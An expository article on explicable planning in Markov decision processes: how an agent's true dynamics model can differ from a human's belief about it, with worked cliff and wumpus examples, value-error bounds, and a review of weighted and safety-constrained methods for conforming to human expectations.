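# When a human's belief about an agent's dynamics is wrong: risk, expectation and acceptable behaviour in planning

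## The agent's model and the human's belief about it

In automated planning, an agent chooses a sequence of actions using a model of which situations can arise, what each action leads to and how good or bad the results are. A person watching the agent also has beliefs about these things, and those beliefs may be wrong. Behaviour that is best in the agent's model can then look wasteful or dangerous to the person.

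Suppose that a robot has to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff, and the shortest route runs along the edge. The robot never slips, so in its own model this route is safe. A person watching thinks that it may slip, so the route looks reckless to them and they would naturally expect a wide detour. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) uses this case as one of its test domains. It also includes a physical case in which the person underestimates the risk. A robot brings a napkin to a woman at a dining table, and she believes that its arm can reach any spot on the table. She expects the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water stands in the way, and in the robot's model a direct reach for that spot knocks the vase over.

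### Markov decision processes

Hanni and colleagues write both the robot's model and the human's belief as Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions under uncertain outcomes. An MDP is a tuple M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩ with five parts:

- S is the set of states, that is, all the situations the model tells apart. In the smaller of the two cliff domains these are the cells of a grid with four rows and five columns.
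- A is the set of actions. The robot on the cliff has four in each cell.
- T is the dynamics. For a state s and an action a, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′.
- R is the reward, a number for each step. The cliff domain has a large gain at the goal, a large loss for going over the edge and a small cost for every other step.
- γ is the discount factor, which usually lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γ^t times its face value.

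"Markov" means that the probabilities in the dynamics depend only on the current state and the chosen action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

An action is deterministic if one next state has probability 1, and stochastic if several next states are possible. The cliff robot's moves are stochastic, since Hanni and colleagues let each one succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in place with probability 0.1. A failed move can delay the robot but cannot make it fall, although the human believes it can. The difference between the agent's model and the human's belief is clearer in their second simulated domain, where an agent collects gold coins in a cave while avoiding a monster, the wumpus. The agent's moves are deterministic, but the human believes they are stochastic.

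A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Planners for stochastic domains look for policies instead of fixed lists of moves, because after an uncertain move the agent may be in any of several places and needs an instruction for each. The expected return of a policy from a state s is the average total reward that the policy collects from there on, with later rewards discounted:

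V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

A policy's expected return is its average return over everything that could happen under the dynamics T. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Because expected return depends on the model as well as the policy, two people who disagree about T will compute different expected returns for the same walk along the same edge.

### Two models of one agent

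The agent plans with the first of the two models, M_R, which Hanni and colleagues call the ground truth. That is a stronger assumption for the dynamics than for the reward and the discount factor. The reward and discount factor are design choices, but the dynamics are a claim about the physical world that engineers can get wrong.

The second is the human's belief model, M_R^H, which is what the human takes the agent's model to be. The subscript names the agent that the model is about, and the superscript names the person who holds it. Other authors write it as M_h^R. M_R^H is a planner's description of what the person expects the agent to be able to do and to aim at, and it does not require the person to think in probabilities.

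M_R^H is the human's belief about the robot, not a model of the human. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a separate symbol, M^H, for the human's own goals and capabilities. A search-and-rescue scenario in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the use of M^H. A robot finds a heavy object in front of an entrance, considers what its human partner can and cannot lift, and moves the object out of the way. This decision does not depend on what the partner thinks about the robot. M_R^H becomes relevant when the partner watches the robot and wonders why it went left. It can be wrong about the robot's strength even if the partner knows their own strength exactly.

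Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that M_R^H describes what the human expects the agent to do, which the agent may be unable to carry out. The agent has no direct access to M_R^H, so it works with an estimate. Hanni and colleagues instead assume that the agent has the human's belief model, either supplied by experts or learned beforehand from human feedback.

### Where the two models can differ

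The central case is a wrong belief about the agent's dynamics. The human may think outcomes are random when they are not, as in the cliff example, or may overlook an obstacle, as in the dining table example. A belief about dynamics can also be out of date. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has just received a software update and can now perform complex manoeuvres its human partner has never seen.

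The human's belief about the reward can also differ from the agent's model. In the napkin experiment, the robot earns the same reward wherever on the table it puts the napkin, but the user believes that only the place near her counts. In the cliff domain, the human believes both that the robot may slip and that the ground near the edge is rougher and carries a larger penalty to cross. The detour the human expects therefore reflects both beliefs, which limits what the domain can show about beliefs about chance.

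A human who is wrong about an agent's discount factor misjudges how far ahead the agent looks. For example, a robot might spend its first minutes clearing a corridor so that later trips go faster. A reward of 100 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about 60 with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5 with γ = 0.9. Someone who believes the robot uses γ = 0.9 when it actually uses 0.99 will see the clearing as wasted time.

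Finally, the human may be wrong about the current state. Hanni and colleagues give the example of a robot that can set a box down either next to a cup close to a person or further away. The nearer spot is harmless if the cup is empty, but if it is full, tipping it over could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to tell whether the cup is full. In the planning problems that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati work with, the model includes the starting state, so it can represent this error directly. The five-part MDP above doesn't include a starting state, so an error about the cup has to be represented in another part, for instance as a false belief about what setting the box down will lead to. Such errors can also develop when no one was wrong at the start. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that in search and rescue, a human and a robot may start with the same model,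 but their models may diverge as the robot's sensors collect more information.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, adds two possible sources of mismatch that lie outside the MDP: what the observer can see of the agent's actions, and how much computation the observer can do. A person with a correct model may still be surprised by a plan that takes too long to think through.

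Hanni and colleagues assume that M_R and M_R^H have the same states and actions. The human and the agent therefore divide up the scene in the same way and consider the same moves, and can differ only about what those moves lead to and what the results are worth. Hanni and colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable for people and machines that share a workspace, but it excludes many cases, such as a person who thinks in terms of rooms and errands watching a robot that plans over its joint angles.

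### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Behaviour is explicable if it is close to what the human, reasoning from M_R^H, expects of the agent. Researchers have measured this closeness in several ways. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, introduced the term. It assumes that people make sense of a plan by attaching a task, such as "collect" or "store", to each action. Its example measure of explicability is the share of actions to which an observer can attach at least one task. If a rover loads a box, drives one cell away and then drives straight back, the observer may find no task that the return trip serves, which would lower the score. A second approach measures the distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan the human would have expected.

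Hanni and colleagues take a third, simpler approach, measuring the explicability of a policy by its expected return in M_R^H. This requires assuming what they call a rational observer, a human who expects a behaviour more strongly when its return in M_R^H is higher. The behaviour the human expects most is then the optimal policy of M_R^H, which a planner can compute with ordinary methods.

The assumption has a background in psychology. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, build on the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. They represent the observer's idea of efficiency by a cost C and score a movement as exp(−C), so a path slightly worse than the best is only slightly less expected. The rational observer of Hanni and colleagues ranks policies without assigning them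 such probabilities. Both versions assume that the person takes the agent to be pursuing its reward and that the person can work out what pursuing it well would look like. The second assumption is demanding in a domain like the wumpus cave, which has more than 2,000 states. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually judge agents this way.

Behaviour can also be legible or predictable. It is legible if it reveals the agent's goal to an observer who does not yet know it, and predictable if an observer who has seen the first steps can foresee the next ones. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses both in terms of probability. Legible behaviour raises the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's real goal. Predictable behaviour raises the probability that the observer, reasoning from the belief model, assigns to how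 the agent will actually continue.

Behaviour can have some of these three properties and lack others. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two objects standing close together moves as expected, but for a while the observer cannot tell which object it will grasp. If the hand swings wide of the other object, its target is clear early on, but the movement looks a little odd. If the observer considers several routes to a goal equally good, each is explicable but none is predictable at the outset. In the cliff example, the observer may know the goal and, once the robot has set off along the edge, foresee every remaining step, yet the walk is still inexplicable. Legibility and predictability reduce a person's uncertainty, whereas explicability depends on whether the behaviour fits a belief that may be false.

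The vocabulary has shifted since the older literature. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formally distinguishes legible from predictable motion, and defines predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer expects, given the goal. This is close to what planning researchers now call "explicable".

### Origins of the two-model setting

The setting grew out of human-aware planning, in which a robot takes the people around it into account when it plans. Work under this name goes back to at least 2006. For about a decade it mostly concerned models of the human, which covered where people would be, what they were trying to do, and how the robot could help them or stay out of their way. In 2015 Zhang and colleagues proposed that the robot also plan with the human's view of the robot. Their example is a robot told to darken a room, which can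 adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, which its owner may not know, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan.

The same university produced much of the work that followed, including the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, which collects several years of it. Most of this research uses deterministic planning, where an action has fixed effects. A human can be wrong about those effects, but representing a false belief about how likely a slip is requires a model with probabilities. Gong and Zhang extended explicable behaviour to MDPs in 2022, and Hanni and colleagues added a guarantee about how much the agent may give up in its own model.

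Views differ on what an agent should do once it is clear that M_R and M_R^H differ. One is that it should behave as the human expects, accepting a somewhat lower return in M_R in order to be understood. A more cautious view is that it may do this only while its return in M_R stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible return in that model. A third is that the agent should keep to its best plan and correct the human's belief by explaining the differences between the models that make the plan look wrong. A fourth is that the agent should first learn what the human believes, because it can neither conform to a belief nor correct it without knowing something about it.

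## How a belief about chance makes an approach look risky

All four views start with a person and an agent who assign different risks to the same route. The wumpus cave of Hanni and colleagues is a good example of how this happens, because the human is wrong about only one thing.

### The wumpus cave

The cave is a five-by-five grid with two gold coins, an exit and a wumpus that moves around. The agent has to get out and can collect coins on the way. It receives +30 for each coin, +100 for reaching the exit and −0.1 for each step. If the agent and the wumpus end up in the same cell, the agent receives −100 and the game ends. The human's belief model has the same rewards.

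The wumpus also behaves the same way in both models. It always chooses at random among the moves that bring it closer to the agent's current cell. The models differ in how the agent moves. In the agent's model, every move succeeds. In the human's belief model, a move succeeds with probability 0.7, veers to each side with probability 0.1, and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1.

This difference changes the best policy. An agent following the optimal policy for M_R most likely collects both coins, spending part of the trip in cells next to the wumpus, and then leaves. An agent following the optimal policy for M_R^H stays away from the wumpus and leaves with one coin. Before discounting and the small penalty for each step, the first trip earns 160 and the second 130. Routes between these two also exist, and they matter for the view that sets a safety limit.

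Whether the walk beside the wumpus is safe depends on how reliably the agent moves. If the wumpus is one cell behind and both move one cell per turn, an agent whose moves never fail can plan a route that stays ahead. In the human's belief model, three moves in ten go wrong, and the wumpus may catch up when the agent stands still or veers off. So the human can find the walk reckless without thinking that the wumpus is fast or that the agent is greedy.

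### The cliff

In the cliff domain, the human again believes that a move takes the robot ahead with probability 0.7, to each side with probability 0.1, and nowhere with probability 0.1. The robot's real moves sometimes fail, but they never carry it sideways. In the smaller grid, the start and the goal lie at the two ends of the bottom row, with three cliff cells between them. The optimal policy in the agent's model, M_R, goes up one row, along the edge and down to the goal. The optimal policy in the human's belief model, M_R^H, climbs to the top row and crosses there, as far from the drop as the grid allows. Hanni and colleagues put the undiscounted return of the edge route at 94 in the agent's model and that of the longest detour at 90, only 4 less. In the human's belief model, each move along the edge has a 10% chance of ending in the cliff, so three such moves carry at least a 27% chance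 of a fall.

However, the human's false belief about the rewards near the edge is enough by itself to produce the detour. In the human's belief model, a cell next to the edge has a penalty of 10 instead of 1, and a cell one row further up has a penalty of 5. If the human kept these rewards but knew that the robot could not slip, they would value the edge route at 67, the middle row at 80 and the top row at 90, so they would still expect the robot to take the top row.

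A better-known version of the cliff is Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard test problem for learning programs adapted from a textbook by Sutton and Barto. Its grid has four rows and twelve columns. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the player back to the start. Moves are certain by default, but an optional setting makes the cliff slippery, so that the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. Only the dynamics differ between the two settings, so the effect of chance can be separated from that of the rewards.

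On this grid, the route along the edge takes 13 steps and the route one row further up takes 15, so the edge route is better by 2 points if moves never slip. Ten of the edge route's moves start directly above the cliff. If each of these had a chance q of slipping into the cliff, the expected loss would be about 10 × q × 100 points, which exceeds 2 once q is above 0.2%. A single slip from the row further up cannot reach the cliff. Someone who believed the chance of a slip was 1 in 200 would therefore expect the player to stay one row back from the edge.

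UC Berkeley's *Project 3*, a programming assignment, has students produce this kind of reversal. In one exercise, the agent starts near an exit with a low reward, and a narrow bridge with a chasm on either side leads to an exit with a high reward. When the noise, the share of moves that end somewhere unintended, is 0.2, the optimal policy does not cross the bridge. Students may change either the noise or the discount factor to make the agent attempt the crossing, and setting the noise to zero works. Another exercise asks for settings that lead the agent to risk a cliff or avoid it, and judges each policy by the path the agent would take without noise. Similarly, when an agent with reliable moves conforms to a human who thinks its moves are unreliable, it follows a policy computed from a model with noise but carries it out without noise.

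### A worked example

How large does the believed chance have to be before a good plan looks like a bad one? A simplified version of the cave with a single decision gives an answer. Suppose that the agent chooses among three plans:

- **Direct path:** the agent collects a coin and leaves, which is worth 130 if it survives. It spends three steps beside the wumpus.
- **Detour:** the agent collects the same coin by a longer route with only one step beside the wumpus. The extra length costs 8, so the plan is worth 122 if it survives.
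- **Leave at once:** the agent takes 100 and never goes near the wumpus.

Let p be the chance of an encounter on each step beside the wumpus. An encounter ends the game with a total of −100, and there is no discounting. (A cost of 8 for the longer route is much higher than it would be in the real cave, where a step costs 0.1, but it makes the trade-off easier to see.)

The agent survives the direct path with probability (1 − p)³, so its expected return is

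V(direct) = 130(1 − p)³ − 100[1 − (1 − p)³] = 230(1 − p)³ − 100

The detour has one dangerous step, which gives

V(detour) = 122(1 − p) − 100p = 222(1 − p) − 100

| Chance of an encounter per step (p) | Direct path | Detour | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 122 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 116.5 | 117.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 97.2 | 110.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 67.7 | 99.8 | 100 |

The ranking of the three plans reverses between p = 0 and p = 0.1. The direct path is best until p reaches about 1.8%, when the detour overtakes it. The direct path falls below leaving at once at about 4.5%, when 230(1 − p)³ drops below 200. The detour stays ahead of leaving until about 9.9%.

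The direct path can look wrong to a human who thinks an accident is unlikely. Someone who believes p = 0.05 expects the direct path to succeed about 86 times out of 100, but still ranks it last. At p = 0.1, the detour and leaving at once are almost equal, so a person with that belief would find either reasonable and only the direct path wrong.

### Why small errors grow along a path

The chance of getting through n dangerous steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks with every step. If the direct path had only one step beside the wumpus, it would be better than leaving as long as p was below 13%. With three steps the limit is 4.5%, and with ten it is 1.4%. A small error in a human's belief about each step can therefore become a large error about the whole path.

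Researchers in reinforcement learning have a general result about this, the simulation lemma, which limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact limit. They track how much of the probability the two models still place on the same states. If the models disagree about at most a share p of the probability at each step, then at least (1 − p)ᵗ of it still overlaps after t steps. For a task of H steps with no discounting, the same rewards in both models and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the two values of a policy can differ by at most

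H − [1 − (1 − p)ᴴ] / p

For a disagreement of 1% per step, this comes to 4.4% of the largest possible total over ten steps and 37% over a hundred.

Lobel and Parr show that no smaller limit would hold by constructing two models that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of dropping into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The second model closely resembles a human's false belief that a robot may fall off a cliff. A mistaken belief in an irreversible accident can therefore cause the largest error in value possible for a disagreement of that size.

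Lobel and Parr also note that a chance p of dropping out acts like a lower discount factor, since it replaces γ with γ(1 − p). A person who thinks the robot may fall at any step therefore gives too little weight to its later rewards, as does a person who thinks the robot is short-sighted.

### Why large losses magnify the error

According to a version of the lemma in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the difference between a policy's values in two models is the sum of the errors at each step, averaged over the paths the policy actually takes. In the worked example, the error at each step is p times the gap between carrying on and being caught. When the human believes p = 0.1 and the true value is 0, the three steps of the direct path contribute 18.6, 20.7 and 23.0, which add up to 62.3, the difference between 130 and 67.7.

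A larger loss makes the same mistake about probability more serious, because each error is a probability multiplied by a gap in value. If the loss from an encounter were 1,000 instead of 100, the direct path would become worse than leaving at once when p reached about 0.9%, instead of 4.5%. People often can't distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 1% by watching, and with losses of this size the difference could decide which plan they expect.

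How much a false belief matters also depends on where the policy goes. Being wrong about the wumpus doesn't change the value the human assigns to leaving at once, because that plan never takes the agent near it. The human can therefore judge most plans correctly and misjudge only those that pass close to the danger.

The larger cliff domain combines a long path with a large loss. The grid has 100 columns and 98 cliff cells, and the penalty for a fall is 1,000. Under the human's belief model, a robot that followed the edge all the way would have at most a 0.9⁹⁸ chance of arriving, about 1 in 30,000. The corresponding figure for the small grid is 73%, even though the human's belief about a single move is the same. In the agent's model, the robot cannot fall in either grid.

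### Errors in both directions

So far the human has overestimated the role of chance and expected the agent to be needlessly cautious (**case A**). The human can also underestimate chance and expect the agent to do something dangerous (**case B**). Both cases treat the agent's model as correct. Swapping the true and believed values of p in the worked example turns case A into case B.

| | Case A | Case B |
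|---|---|---|
| p in the agent's model | 0 | 0.1 |
| p in the human's belief model | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plan the human expects | Leave at once | Direct path |
| Value of that plan in the agent's model | 100 | 67.7 |
| Best plan in the agent's model | Direct path (130) | Leave at once (100) |
| Average loss if the agent does what the human expects | 30 | 32.3 |

If the agent follows its own best plan, it looks reckless in case A and timid in case B. If it does what the human expects, it loses almost the same amount on average in both cases, but in different ways. In case A, it gives up 30 points every time and is never in danger. In case B, it earns 130 in about 73 runs out of 100 and meets the wumpus in the other 27. Most people would care about the difference between a small, certain loss and an occasional disaster, but an average return does not show it.

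Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from following a policy that is optimal in the wrong model is at most the wrong model's error about the plan that is really best plus its error about the plan it recommends. In both cases here, this sum is 62.3, about twice the actual loss, and all of the error concerns the direct path. The human thinks the agent should avoid that path in case A but expects the agent to take it in case B, so in case B the human is wrong about the route the agent would take to conform.

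Both simulated domains of Hanni and colleagues belong to case A. Their napkin experiment is closer to case B, although the user there is also wrong about the rewards. She expects the agent to reach directly for the napkin, but in the agent's model this is certain to knock over the vase, which brings a penalty of 10 and ends the task. This is an extreme version of case B because she gives that outcome no chance.

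Case B can also arise when someone treats a likely outcome as a certain one. In an exercise from MIT, an agent can cross a river of lava on a shaky bridge in 10 steps or walk around the river in 12. The agent has a 49% chance of falling at each step on the bridge. The exercise accompanies a planning shortcut that replaces each uncertain action with its most likely outcome. A planner using this shortcut assumes the agent will never fall, so it chooses the bridge because it is shorter. If all ten steps are on the bridge, the real chance of reaching the other side is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. A person who reasons that each step will probably be fine makes the same mistake.

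The same belief can be correct at one time and wrong at another. *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section, gives the example of a robot whose route passes near the top of a flight of stairs. This may be the best route for a robot that carries out its plan exactly, but it can be dangerous for one that is still learning, because it tries some actions at random to find out what they do. Someone who watched the robot during training would be right to think that its movements were partly random, but if they still believed this after training ended, they would be in case A. Someone who first saw the robot after training, and did not know that it had started learning again, would be in case B.

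## The view that the agent should act as the human expects

Researchers who hold the first of the four views consider a plan worse if it looks reckless or timid to the person watching, and they want the agent to give up some return to avoid giving that impression.

### Why surprising behaviour is costly

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These may be the best moves for the car because it senses and steers better than a person does, but a passenger who assumes that it drives about as well as they do will find them reckless. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that a robot takes up people's attention when they cannot make sense of it, which can reduce productivity, safety and trust. Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to a factory worker whose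 task is unrelated to the robot's, since the worker can concentrate if the robot behaves as expected.

The agent could instead explain itself, but only if it can communicate. Kulkarni and colleagues note that when it cannot, behaving as expected may be its only option. Listening to an explanation also takes attention, especially during a critical mission or when the person has several false beliefs. An explanation may also fail to correct some false beliefs. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang focus mainly on beliefs that come from ingrained biases, which they assume do not easily change as the person watches the agent.

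Even supporters of this view do not want the agent to plan with M_R^H alone, because the resulting plans may be impossible for the agent to execute or have far too high a cost. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use M_R^H as a guide and weigh it against the agent's own costs.

### Cost plus a weighted distance

Zhang and colleagues express this trade-off as a single quantity for the agent to minimise:

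cost(π) + α · dist(π, π^H)

Here π is the agent's plan, π^H is the plan the human expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α is a weight chosen by the designer. When α is zero, the agent ignores the human's expectations, and as α grows, it accepts a higher plan cost to match them more closely.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance without assuming that the agent knows M_R^H. They train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence, on plans whose actions already have task labels. The trained model predicts which actions in a new plan a person could connect to a task, and the planner searches for efficient plans with few unexplained actions.

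Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks are heavy and take more effort to lift, but people cannot tell them from the light ones. The robot may therefore make extra moves with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one, which looks like wasted effort. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers. They could connect 77.8% of the actions to the task when the planner considered only plan cost, and 97.3% when it also considered explicability. Their average rating of the plans' comprehensibility rose from 6.92 to 9.65 out of 10. The researchers chose problems where the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the results do not indicate how often such plans occur.

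Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the agent does have M_R^H, and compute the expected plans from it. They measure the distance between two plans in three ways: by which actions they contain, by which actions set up the conditions for others, and by how similar their states are as the plans unfold. The action distance, for example, is 1 minus the share of distinct actions that appear in both plans, so two plans that share three of their five distinct actions are 0.4 apart. This measure ignores order, so it can't distinguish a car that signals before changing lanes, which is explicable, from one that signals afterwards, which is not. They fit a regression model to people's scores to predict explicability from the three distances together.

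Twenty licensed drivers scored example plans for a simulated car and answered questions about how it should behave. The majority answers were included in M_R^H. Ten people then scored plans for 13 new problems. They gave the explicable plan a higher score than the lowest-cost plan in all 13, and in seven the explicable plan had a higher cost.

A second test used a delivery robot that could carry a drink and an electronic device on one tray or make separate trips. Nine people scored plans for eight problems and preferred the separate trips, which had a higher plan cost. Kulkarni and colleagues say that the cup could in fact tip over and spill onto the device. If the robot's costs left out that risk, the human's belief was more accurate than the robot's model, and acting as the human expected also protected the robot from its own error.

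These tests support the claim that a planner can make behaviour look more sensible to people. They are weaker evidence that this improves trust or teamwork, because participants judged recordings, simulations and pictures instead of working with the robot.

### Matching the chances the human expects

When actions are stochastic, the same policy can lead to different trajectories, that is, different sequences of states and actions. Gong and Zhang therefore compare how likely each trajectory is with how likely the human thinks it is. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

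D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = Σ p_A(τ) log [p_A(τ) / p_H(τ)]

The sum runs over all trajectories τ. The agent produces τ with probability p_A(τ), and the human expects it with probability p_H(τ). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the agent often does things the human considers very unlikely. Gong and Zhang use the negative of the divergence as the explicability score, so the best possible score is zero. The agent maximises its expected return in M_R plus λ times this score.

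Gong and Zhang considered rewarding trajectories that have a high probability in the human's model, but rejected the idea because a policy can produce an expected trajectory too often. If the human expects the agent to turn left one time in ten, an agent that always turns left does not match that expectation.

In the simplified wumpus example, suppose that the human knows which path the agent will take, so the human and the agent can differ only in their beliefs about its outcome. In case A, the agent always survives the direct path, but the human gives it a 72.9% chance of surviving. The divergence is −log 0.729, or about 0.32. For the detour it is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so the detour scores better.

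In case B, the agent meets the wumpus in about 27 out of 100 runs on the direct path, but the human thinks this cannot happen, so the divergence is infinite. The human expects the agent to choose this path but does not expect what happens on it, and the KL score counts both. The score therefore gives some protection against conforming to a dangerous belief. This protection is much weaker if the human allows for even a small risk. If the human believes the chance is 1% per step, the divergence falls to about 0.39, which other terms in the objective can easily outweigh.

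### One reward for two unknowns

To compute the score, the agent seems to need both the human's belief about the dynamics, T_H, and the policy the human expects, π_H. Gong and Zhang show that it needs only a combination of the two. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chance of each action and the chance of each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each step contributes

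u_H = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

Gong and Zhang call u_H a surrogate reward. Suppose someone finds it unlikely that a robot will walk along a cliff and arrive safely. They may expect it to fall or to take another route, but the agent does not need to distinguish these beliefs because both lower u_H. However, an agent that has learned only u_H cannot identify which belief is wrong, so it could not determine what to correct.

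The agent learns u_H from comparisons. It acts in the environment, records what happens and uses the recordings to estimate the true dynamics. A person then sees pairs of short recorded segments and says which one is more expected. The agent adjusts u_H until it predicts these answers, treating the chance that the person picks the first segment as

exp(Σu₁) / [exp(Σu₁) + exp(Σu₂)]

where Σu₁ and Σu₂ are the total surrogate rewards of the two segments. It then improves its policy using the ordinary reward plus λ times the surrogate reward, and repeats the process with new recordings.

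The learned u_H is only an approximation. The first term in the formula depends on the next state, but the network that represents u_H receives only the current state and action. When an action has several possible outcomes, the network can at best learn some average over them.

The full objective also includes terms for how random the agent's policy and its environment are. By itself, the environment term would make the agent favour places where outcomes are uncertain. An exact u_H would cancel this preference wherever the human's belief about the dynamics was right, and outweigh it where the belief was wrong. If u_H is a learned approximation, the agent may still favour randomness.

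### Tests of Explicable Policy Search

Gong and Zhang first tested the method, Explicable Policy Search (EPS), in four simulated navigation tasks, with a programmed model of a human answering the comparisons. Only the human's belief about the dynamics was wrong. The agent received 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into a pit. The table compares EPS with a standard learning method that uses only the reward in M_R.

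| Task | Human's false belief | What the EPS agent did | Return with EPS | Return with reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is more likely to fall when close to the pit | Took a detour around the pit | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | Same, with the pit moved | Took a detour around the pit | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| 3 | The agent slips on ice but handles sand well; in fact it gets stuck on sand | Crossed the ice, against expectation | 96.8 | 94.5 |
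| 4 | Same, but in fact the agent can cross sand slowly | Crossed the sand, as expected | 92.4 | 93.3 |

In the first, second and fourth tasks, the agent lost less than 2 points by conforming. The third task comes closest to case B, because the human expects the agent to take a route on which it would get stuck. EPS avoided that route, while a method that learned only from the human's answers had an average return of −50.8. This is the best evidence that an agent with a weighted objective can conform except when doing so would greatly lower its return.

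The explicability scores in these tests are harder to interpret. A negative KL divergence cannot be above zero, but the reported scores for EPS are between 92 and 95. The scores also closely follow the returns for every method, including those that did badly, so they appear to include the return. If so, the gap between return and score is a better guide to the mismatch than the score alone. EPS has a smaller gap than the reward-only method in all four tasks, with 0.7 against 4.9 in the first.

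Gong and Zhang then ran an online study of a simulated car on a motorway. The car in front slows suddenly on a sleety day. Braking works poorly on the slippery road, so the best response in M_R is to change lanes at once. Of the 14 people who gave usable answers in the training phase, 12 expected the car to brake effectively. This belief made the situation look safer than it was, as in case B. Gong and Zhang attribute the belief to drivers' familiarity with normal roads. They say the sleet makes the car's movements more random, but describe those movements as deterministic in their appendix, so the participants may have misjudged how well the brakes worked rather than how random the movements were.

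Eleven new participants rated three behaviours from 1 to 10:

| Behaviour | Average rating | Return in M_R |
|---|---|---|
| EPS: brakes, then changes lanes | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Human feedback only: brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Reward only: changes lanes at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |

The car that followed only human feedback came dangerously close to the one in front. The EPS car did some of what people expected but avoided that danger, and people rated it highest. Gong and Zhang report a statistically significant difference among the three ratings (p = 0.037). However, the sample is small, and they analysed the 33 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant rated all three behaviours. They also report no pairwise tests, so it is uncertain whether people preferred EPS to each alternative.

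### What a weight cannot guarantee

In all these experiments, Gong and Zhang set the weight λ by hand. They used values between 2.0 and 2.8 for the navigation tasks and 2.0 for the car. They also tried values from 0 to 3 in the navigation tasks and found that a higher λ brought behaviour closer to what the human expected. They recommend choosing λ separately for each domain.

The three plans from the wumpus example show why this is difficult. Suppose the agent maximises its expected return in M_R plus λ times the plan's expected return in M_R^H, the measure of explicability that Hanni and colleagues use.

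| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 130 + 67.7λ | 67.7 + 130λ |
| Detour | 122 + 99.8λ | 99.8 + 122λ |
| Leave at once | 100 + 100λ | 100 + 100λ |

In case A, the agent switches from the direct path to the detour once λ exceeds about 0.25. It loses 8 points by switching and faces no danger, which seems a small concession. It keeps choosing the detour until λ reaches about 110.

In case B, a λ of 0.01 is enough to make the agent take the detour instead of leaving at once. Its average return falls by just 0.2, but its chance of meeting the wumpus rises from zero to 10%. Once λ exceeds about 4, the agent takes the direct path and that chance rises to 27%. A designer who tested only case A would see the same harmless detour at λ = 1 and λ = 5, and would not learn that λ = 5 is much more dangerous in case B, where the human's error is in the opposite direction.

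The two returns may also be on different scales. If every reward in M_R^H were ten times larger, the human would rank the plans as before and expect the same behaviour. But in case B the agent would take the direct path once λ exceeded 0.4, so a weight of 1 would no longer keep it off that path. A given λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. The same problem affects EPS, which combines rewards in M_R with a surrogate reward that Gong and Zhang rescale after learning it.

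Hanni and colleagues argue that the earlier work can let the agent give up too much in M_R and behave unsafely, because cost and explicability are on different scales and the weight sets no limit on what the agent may lose. Zhang co-authored both this critique and the main papers that developed the weighted approach. A forerunner of the EPS paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, had already warned that biased feedback could lead agents away from their intended purpose, with severe consequences. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) found that researchers had still done little to include safety, especially for agents that learn.

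A designer could respond by increasing the penalty for accidents in the agent's reward. If the penalty for an encounter were 1,000 instead of 100 in both models, the agent in case B would not take the direct path until λ reached about 23. There would still be a threshold, and the designer would have to know roughly where it is.

Removing the weight can make matters worse. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020), the robot first finds the plans that best match the human's expectations and then chooses the lowest-cost one. In the wumpus example, this rule would make the agent leave at once in case A and always take the direct path in case B, however large the loss from an encounter.

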